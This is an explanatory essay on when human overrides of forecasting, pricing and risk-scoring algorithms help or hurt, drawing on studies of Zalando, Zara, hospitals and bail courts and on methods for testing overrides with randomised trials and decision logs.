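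In Fahimnia and colleagues' own experiment, with 313 participants who were mostly experienced forecasters, promotions made this worse when the target was high. Inventory software normally adds its own safety margin, so a planner who also raises the forecast counts the cost of running out twice. If expected demand is 100 and the software adds 30 units for safety, a planner who has already raised the forecast by 20 ends up with 150 units.

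A spare-parts merchant could have increased profit by raising forecasts for valuable parts if the retailer's algorithm held too little stock of them. The merchant would then have been using the forecast to correct the stocking rule, and the retailer would do better to fix the rule itself.

### Small and large changes to supply-chain forecasts

The best-known evidence on adjustments comes from *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which compared the software's forecasts with the final forecasts and actual sales at four companies. The companies made or sold pharmaceuticals, food, household products and general retail goods, and the study covered more than 60,000 forecasts.

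*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the same companies, describes how they made their forecasts. Simple software extended each product's past sales into the future. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then met to agree on the final number, using promotion plans, weather forecasts and news from customers. The three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 per cent of their monthly forecasts, while the retailer changed between 8 and 14 per cent of its weekly ones. The data covered at most three years, so even the longest monthly series had only 36 observations.

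On average, the changes improved accuracy. Small changes were more common and tended to reduce accuracy, while larger ones tended to increase it. The larger changes' success is impressive because a change helps only if more than half of it was needed, and this condition is harder to meet when the change is large.

*Human judgment* suggests that large changes to the software's forecasts usually reflected promotions and other foreseeable events that the software had left out, while small ones came from distrust of the software and attempts to influence other departments. For example, a salesperson whose target depends on the forecast may lower it to make the target easier to beat, and a manager under pressure to meet a company goal may raise it.

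Firms would be better off asking planners for a reason than banning small changes. The planners chose the size of each change, and presumably made large ones when they knew something important. Faced with a minimum of 20 per cent, a planner who wanted to add 5 per cent might just add 20.

Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and more often moved the forecast the wrong way, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism. They were also larger. Among the manufacturers, the median increase was 20 per cent and the mean was 58 per cent, so a few must have been very large. The median decrease was 14 per cent and the mean was 22 per cent. A forecast cannot fall by more than 100 per cent but can rise by any amount, so a limit on planners' increases might have been useful.

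Later studies, which Fahimnia and colleagues review, give a less tidy picture:

- In a pharmaceutical company, Syntetos and colleagues (2010) found that adjustments improved forecasts and also had a significant effect on stock and service levels.
- At a manufacturer, Trapero and colleagues (2013) found that adjustments for promotions could help but were often too large.
- De Baets and Harvey (2020) found the reverse, with people forecasting too little during promotions and too much at other times. Giving them a statistical forecast that already allowed for promotions almost eliminated both biases and cut random error by 20 per cent.
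- Broeke and colleagues (2019) looked at timing. Changes made closer to the sale tended to be larger and more often upward, but were not consistently more accurate.

The third result matters most for a firm with good software. *Human judgment* notes that good statistical models for promotions now exist, so planners there may have lost much of the advantage they had over simple software. The 2009 finding is therefore stronger evidence that people can fill a known gap in a model than evidence that large changes will always help.

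### Zalando's overrides

A firm can test managers' price overrides without knowing the best price. It charges the software's price for some products and the manager's price for others, then compares the profits. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such tests at Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers.

Zalando's software predicts how much of each product would sell in each country at 15 different discounts, then chooses discounts of up to 70 per cent to maximise predicted profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers can override the result, but only by lowering the price. They follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales figures. But the average category contains about 39,000 products, and a manager sets one discount for a product in all countries, so a coat that should be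 20 per cent off in Italy and 40 per cent off in Poland might be discounted by 30 per cent in both.

Zalando has more than 50 million customers a year and a huge amount of data in total, but it may have very little on any one coat in any one country. Only a small share of its products sell in large numbers at any one time, and fashions change too quickly for most products to build up a long record.

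The first experiment ran for 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, the researchers ranked the managers' overrides by comparing the profit margin predicted at the manager's price with the margin predicted at the software's price, and used only the worse half. They blocked a random selection of these without telling the managers. The second experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries, covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides of every quality.

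| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse-ranked half only | Up by about a third | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13%, not statistically significant |
| Second experiment, worse-ranked half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +11%, not statistically significant |
| Second experiment, better-ranked half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

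The bottom row is evidence in favour of the managers. Blocking their better-ranked overrides reduced Zalando's profit on those products by about a third, which means the overrides had been raising profit by nearly half. Across all overrides in the second experiment, the plausible effect of blocking them on profit ranges from a 29 per cent loss to a 4 per cent gain.

The gain of 237 per cent in the first experiment is measured against a small profit. At the managers' prices, one half of the sample was making a loss and the other a profit, so any improvement looks large as a percentage. The second experiment tested the same part of the ranking and found only a small and uncertain gain. Both experiments were also short. Blocking the discounts left far more clothes unsold, and a fortnight is not long enough to see what Zalando eventually got for them.

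Huelden and colleagues think the better overrides probably worked because managers could exceed the limits Zalando places on its own software, although private information about fashion is another possible explanation. These limits, such as a maximum discount and a maximum price change from one week to the next, protect Zalando from uncertain forecasts. In some cases, the software's own predictions supported a deeper discount, but a limit prevented it. The manager then improved the price by removing the limit, the opposite of what happens at the fuel station.

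If that is right, Zalando may not need the managers for these gains. It could relax the limits wherever the predictions strongly support a deeper discount, and test the result in the same way. Huelden and colleagues instead propose accepting only the overrides that the predictions support. This would probably work better than accepting or blocking every override. But the predictions leave out what only the manager knows, so the filter may block an override based on a new trend as well as one based on overconfidence.

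### Slow prices and old habits

A person with useful information may still act on it too slowly. In a study of price recommendations for hotel rooms by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, managers had private information, or believed they did, but did not necessarily set better prices than the algorithm. According to Huelden and colleagues, the study used observational data and focused on how slow and costly human decisions can be.

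Delay in changing prices can cancel out the benefit of a manager's knowledge. Suppose a hotel manager's knowledge of local events would lower the expected squared pricing error by 25. The best room price drifts randomly, with a variance of 9 a day, and the software adjusts to it every day. If the manager changes the price only once a week, the price charged is on average three days out of date, which adds 3 × 9 = 27 to the squared error, so the hotel would do slightly better with the software. If the manager changed the price every other day, the delay would add only 4.5, and the hotel would do better with the manager.

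People can be slow to use discretion. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that let local managers set prices so that they could use what they knew about their area. The managers didn't start using this discretion until two months into the experiment, so a six-week trial would have found that it made no difference. Once they did start, they tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

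People can keep using a rule of thumb even after better software is introduced. Zara holds clearance sales of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and a manager in each country usually changes the prices once a week. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommended markdowns raised revenue by almost 6 per cent. When Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers ignored the recommendations too often. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven of these clearance sales to find out why.

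Before they had the software, managers tracked how long the stock would last and merged price categories to reduce the number of decisions, and they continued to do both afterwards. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week needed to sell the remaining stock was associated with a 2.3 per cent higher probability of departing from the recommendation and, when managers did depart from it, a 10.8 per cent larger deviation. For each additional price to set, the corresponding increases were 6.8 per cent and 22.6 per cent. Franchise managers, by contrast, showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set.

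These patterns don't seem to come from private information, since the software already had the stock levels and the number of prices. But the study doesn't measure what each deviation cost, and some may have reflected information that the software lacked. The clearest practical result is that franchises followed more recommendations when Zara made the revenue figure that the software was maximising easier to interpret. Showing managers the figure had no significant effect by itself, but adding a reference point raised the share of recommendations followed by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4 per cent.

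A talk summary from the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) describes shop managers who delayed orders that a replenishment system recommended, placed orders it did not recommend, and increased the quantity when they followed its advice. The managers may have been responding partly to local conditions, but consistently ordering both late and too much suggests they were not.

Software can sometimes keep a person's knowledge while removing their inconsistency. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), whose work Huelden and colleagues summarise, built a model of a company's salespeople from their past pricing decisions. In a field experiment, the model's recommendations increased profits. Because the model had learned only from the salespeople's decisions, part of the gain probably came from applying their usual judgement more consistently. It could not take account of information missing from its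 data, such as what a customer had said on the phone that morning.

### The field studies compared

The studies differ in what people could change and in how much the software had to learn from, as well as in their results.

| Study | What people could change | Data behind the software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha, spare parts | Veto the removal of a part | Detailed histories for most parts, little for new ones | Profit down 5.77% overall, but up more than 23% for growth-stage parts |
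| Kesavan and colleagues, spare parts | The forecast, before software chose the stock | 97% established products, though individual parts sell rarely | Profit up 4.92%, almost all from the top fifth of products by margin |
| Fildes and colleagues, four companies | The final forecast | Past sales only; the study's data covered up to three years | More accurate on average; small changes hurt and large ones helped |
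| Huelden and colleagues, Zalando, first experiment | The price, downwards only | Many products, but short and sparse records for each | Worse-ranked overrides lowered profit |
| Huelden and colleagues, Zalando, second experiment | The price, downwards only | The same | No clear effect overall; better-ranked overrides raised profit |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, Zara | The recommended markdown | New products every season, in recurring groups | Software raised revenue almost 6% in the pilot; managers later often ignored it |

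## How to find out whether overrides help

Zalando learned what its managers' overrides were worth by blocking some of them at random. Most firms don't do this, so they see the result of the decision they made but not of the one they rejected. When the fuel station cuts a price from $5.10 to $5.00, it learns what it earns at $5.00, but not what it would have earned that day at $5.10.

### Which results go missing

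Forecasts mostly avoid this problem. If a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 130 and customers buy 120, the software was off by 20 and the planner by 10. To compare them, the firm only has to save the software's original forecast.

The exception is a shop that runs out of stock. Suppose the software forecasts demand of 130 units, the planner lowers this to 100, and the shop stocks 100 and sells them all. Sales match the planner's forecast exactly, but demand could have been 100 or 200.

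Some investment decisions also allow a full comparison, because market prices show what a rejected trade would have earned. Bianchi and Brière, whose study the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises, made this comparison for a robo-advisor that recommends trades but leaves the decision to the investor. Investors lost very little by keeping control instead of fully automating their trades.

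A lender can measure the effect of overrides that approve loans, but not of those that reject them. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns €500 and a default costs €5,000. An officer approves 100 applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, and 95 repay. The lender knows that these overrides earned it €22,500, since rejecting the applicants would have earned nothing. The officer also rejects 100 applicants whom the algorithm would have approved. If 95 of them would have repaid, these overrides cost the lender €22,500, but if only 80 would have, they saved it €60,000. The lender can't tell which is true. Similarly, in bail decisions, nobody learns whether a defendant whom the judge detained would have come back to court.

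### A person who never finds out

Someone who works with an algorithm for years might be expected to learn how good it is. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show why this may not happen, even to someone who reasons carefully. In their model, a person supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The machine is either better or worse than the person, who doesn't know which. Each case goes as follows:

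1. The doctor and the machine each judge whether the patient has the disease.
2. The doctor combines the two judgements, giving the machine more weight the more likely it seems to be the better type, and performs a biopsy if the probability of disease is high enough.
3. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right, and the doctor updates the belief about the machine. Without a biopsy, the belief stays the same.

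De Véricourt and Gurkan call the last step "verification bias". They also assume that the doctor always does what seems best for the current patient, and so never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have the disease, and that the doctor performs a biopsy if the probability of disease is at least 10 per cent. Suppose also that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's.

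| | Sick patients identified | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80% | 85% |
| Better type of machine | 90% | 90% |
| Worse type of machine | 60% | 80% |

By Bayes' rule, the doctor should follow the machine when more than about 78 per cent sure that it is the better type, and ignore it when less than about 34 per cent sure. In between, the doctor should perform a biopsy if the machine flags disease or the doctor suspects it.

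Suppose the machine is the better type and the doctor has come to follow it. Among 1,000 patients, it leads to 90 biopsies that find the disease and 90 that don't. Each biopsy that finds the disease multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each needless one multiplies them by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. One of each therefore multiplies the odds by 0.75, so with equal numbers the doctor loses confidence in the machine.

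The doctor is leaving out the machine's main advantage. The machine correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients, while the worse type would clear only 720, but those patients have no biopsy and so don't affect the doctor's belief. Once the doctor trusts the machine so little that they rely on their own judgement, the biopsies include patients whom the machine would have cleared. The doctor then sees that the machine was right about them, and their belief in it recovers. This cycle continues forever, so the doctor never settles on either following the machine or ignoring it.

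If α is the share of sick patients a machine identifies, β the share of healthy patients it clears, and p the share of patients who are sick, a doctor who follows the better machine tends to lose faith in it when

p · α_B · log(α_B/α_W) < (1 − p) · (1 − β_B) · log((1 − β_W)/(1 − β_B)).

B and W stand for the better and worse types. In the example, this happens when fewer than about 16 per cent of patients are sick.

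The opposite mistake is possible when the disease is common. Suppose half of all patients are sick and the doctor performs a biopsy when the probability of disease is at least a half. Per 1,000 patients, following the worse machine then leads to 300 biopsies that find the disease and 100 needless ones. The doctor may become certain that this machine is the better type.

De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor who makes proper use of the cases without a biopsy always learns the truth. For example, when the machine clears a patient whom the doctor also thinks is healthy, their agreement is weak evidence in the machine's favour. In the example with the rarer disease, the doctor needs to give such evidence only about 40 per cent of its proper weight to escape the cycle. The doctor also learns the truth if the correct answer eventually becomes known in every case, which a hospital could try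 to arrange through follow-up appointments. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, Gurkan similarly recommends learning from machines constantly instead of selectively.

According to the special issue's introduction, the model suggests that persistent overriding is a sign of a worse machine, but this test fails if people overreact to a machine's mistakes. In the example, a doctor who gives each mistake more than about 2.1 times its proper weight ends up permanently ignoring the better machine. Experienced staff's opinion of the software, good or bad, is therefore no substitute for a firm's own measurement.

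### Testing for knowledge that the algorithm lacks

A firm can check whether its staff know something useful without seeing what would have happened under other decisions. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test based on cases that look the same to the algorithm:

1. Pair up cases with identical or nearly identical inputs.
2. Count the mistakes in the person's actual judgements.
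3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two judgements, then count the mistakes again. Repeat this many times.
4. If the swapped judgements rarely do as well as the real ones, the person can tell apart cases that the algorithm can't.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who arrived at three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure, rates a patient's risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. An admission counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. A discharge counted as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within that time.

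| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Scores above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Scores above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Scores above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors seem to add something that accuracy alone doesn't show. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. In the other pairs, the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap made no difference. If the doctors had been guessing, the 44 pairs where a swap mattered would have split about evenly.

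However, the doctors' decisions may have affected the outcomes. A patient who went home and recovered might have received urgent treatment if admitted, but the study counts that patient as not having needed admission, which makes the doctors look better. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited, because a specialist usually decides on treatment after admission and the records show which patients came back. The problem could still explain some of the 42 pairs.

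Even a clear result doesn't justify letting doctors override the score whenever they like. Their extra information might be something the hospital could add to the formula, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. The test also doesn't show which patients need a doctor's opinion. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients by the nine inputs into 669 groups, most too small to analyse.

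*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* solves this by forming larger groups of cases that no model of a chosen type can tell apart. With decision trees that use at most three questions about each patient, seven groups were enough. Within each group, the hospital can predict outcomes from the doctors' decisions. Let c be the covariance between decisions and outcomes in a group, and let δ be the largest covariance between any model's predictions and outcomes there. If both decisions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, using the doctors' decisions lowers the squared error by at least 4c² − 2δ compared with any of the models.

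Suppose 30 per cent of a group need admission and no model can predict which ones, so δ is zero. The doctors admit half the group. Of those they admit, 50 per cent need it, compared with 10 per cent of those they send home. The covariance is then 0.10, and using the doctors' decisions lowers the squared error by 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.17. In a group where the covariance is zero, the hospital could rely on the score and save the doctors' time. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* found that human judgement added substantial value even where several models agreed, so agreement between models is not enough to identify groups with zero covariance.

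The test is harder to interpret when a decision is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advisers, testing whether their actions predict students' later results beyond what administrative data can explain. If they do, the advisers may have known which students needed help, but the help may also have changed the results. Price overrides have the same problem, because a lower price normally increases sales even if the manager chose the products at random.

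### What randomly assigned judges reveal

When courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers have a partial substitute for an experiment. Each judge receives a similar mix of defendants, but lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, so researchers can observe how those defendants behave when released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. For example, two judges might each handle 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, and 144 of them miss theirs. An algorithm then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900. If 50 of those 100 missed court, detaining all 100 would leave 800 people released and 130 missed dates, 14 fewer than under the strict judge. This comparison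 uses only people whose behaviour the court observed.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people. But in the method illustrated here, the algorithm starts with people a lenient judge has already released. It may therefore benefit from information that only the judge had, so the comparison doesn't show how well the algorithm would do alone.

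The study asks whether an algorithm could improve on judges, but a court that already uses one needs to know whether judges improve on the algorithm. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal courts by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), treats these as separate questions. It finds that judges often override algorithms, but that there is little evidence on when this helps. The tools leave plenty of room for improvement. In a review of six used before trial, a tool typically had a 64 to 73 per cent chance of giving a higher score to a person who went on to offend or miss court than to one who didn't. Guessing would give a 50 per cent chance.

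In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges' overrides, using differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm and seemed to make more use of relevant private information.

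A firm could copy this design by assigning loan applications to officers at random, and then let only the best officers override the algorithm. Some of them may just have been lucky. If 100 officers each made 50 overrides, and each override had a 50% chance of being right, about 10 officers would get at least 30 right. The firm should therefore choose officers using one set of overrides and test them on another.

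### What a trial costs

A randomised trial, like those at Zalando and the car-parts retailer, is the most direct way to measure the effect of overrides when a firm can't see what would have happened without them. Managers enter their changes as usual, and the firm applies some and blocks others at random. It then compares profit only on the items that managers wanted to change, since the others would just add noise.

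Profit varies so much between items that such trials have to be large. Let σ be the standard deviation of profit per item and d the smallest difference the firm wants to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/d²

items. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. If σ equals the average profit and the firm wants to detect a 2 per cent change, σ/d is 50 and

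n = 2 × 7.84 × 2,500 = 39,200.

Detecting a 1 per cent change would take four times as many items as detecting a 2 per cent change. With only 5,000 items in each group, the firm would detect a true 2 per cent change about 17 per cent of the time, so it could conclude very little from finding no significant effect. If it ran the trial on all its items and managers changed only a tenth of them, the average effect would shrink from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and each group would need 3.9 million items.

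The trial also costs money. If the average item earns €100 and overrides raise that by 2 per cent, blocking 39,200 overrides loses €78,400. The firm can reduce this cost by blocking a smaller share. If it blocks 15 per cent, it needs about 154,000 overrides in total instead of 78,400, but blocks only about 23,000. Adjusting for past profits can save more. If past profits explain three-quarters of the variation between items, the adjustment cuts the number needed in each group to 9,800.

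The formula is valid only if items don't affect each other. If a manager marks down one black coat, customers may buy it instead of another in the comparison group, which makes the markdown look more profitable than it was. The firm can avoid this by randomising whole categories, but the trial must then be larger. With 50 items per category and a correlation of 0.05 between the profits of items in the same category, the number of items needed rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about 135,000 per group.

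### Using separate records

A firm may instead have records from one period when it used the software's decisions and another when it recorded the manager's caps. If the decisions and caps are independent, these records are enough to check Chen and colleagues' simpler conditions, which require only U (the software's loss from overshooting), q (how often the cap is too low) and h (the average loss when the cap is too low).

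Suppose the software's forecasts are too high half the time, the caps are too low on a fifth of days, and U is 12. If h is 9, the cap must help, because h is less than U. If h is 150, the cap does harm, because q · h · P(A > θ) is 0.2 × 150 × 0.5 = 15, which is more than U. If h is 30, that product is only 3, but h is still more than U, so we can't tell from the records whether the cap helps.

The software's errors and the cap's errors must be independent here. For example, the software might be exactly right on weekdays and 10 units too high at weekends, while the manager's cap is 3 units too low on weekdays and too high to take effect at weekends. Separate records give U = 2/7 × 100, or about 28.6, and h = 9, so the cap appears certain to help. But it never corrects an overshoot, and it raises the average squared error by about 6.4. Checking weekdays separately would reveal the problem,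 because U is zero on those days.

The same failure can occur whenever the manager sees the software's number before choosing a cap, or when the same news affects both. For forecasts, it is better to record the software's number and the cap every day. Once the true figure is known, the firm can calculate the cap's exact effect without assuming independence or the simpler conditions.

### Keeping a log and retiring old limits

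All these methods depend on good records. For each override, a firm should save the software's original number, the final number, the inputs available at the time, the software version and the person's reason. The person should give the reason before the result is known, because hindsight may make it sound better than it was. The firm should also record the cases that people left alone. Without them, a manager who failed to adjust for half the football matches could look perfect.

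When the same reason for overrides keeps coming up, it suggests that the software lacks an input. If 18 of the fuel station's 60 overrides in a year mention football matches, the station should check whether demand really was higher on those days. If it was, the station can add the fixture list to the software and leave the manager to watch for surprises. People can also learn from the software. The special issue's introduction describes a system called Fusion, in which people and an algorithm gave each other feedback while classifying messages from cybersecurity forums, and both improved over eight rounds.

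A firm can also use the log to decide which limits to remove. Suppose the station caps its demand forecasts at 150 and the software forecasts 200. With squared-error loss, the cap helped if demand turned out to be below 175 and did harm if it was higher. A cap that usually does harm is probably out of date, perhaps because a new housing estate has brought more customers. There is less reason to remove a cap that hasn't changed a forecast all year, because it has done no harm and may still catch errors from a broken data feed.

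A price cap can't be checked this way, so the station would have to lift it on some randomly chosen days and compare profits. If a full trial would take too long, the station can at least review the original reason for each cap on a set date and whenever the vendor updates the software. Results from before an update describe the old software, so a trial that takes two years to reach 39,200 items per group may measure a program the firm no longer uses.
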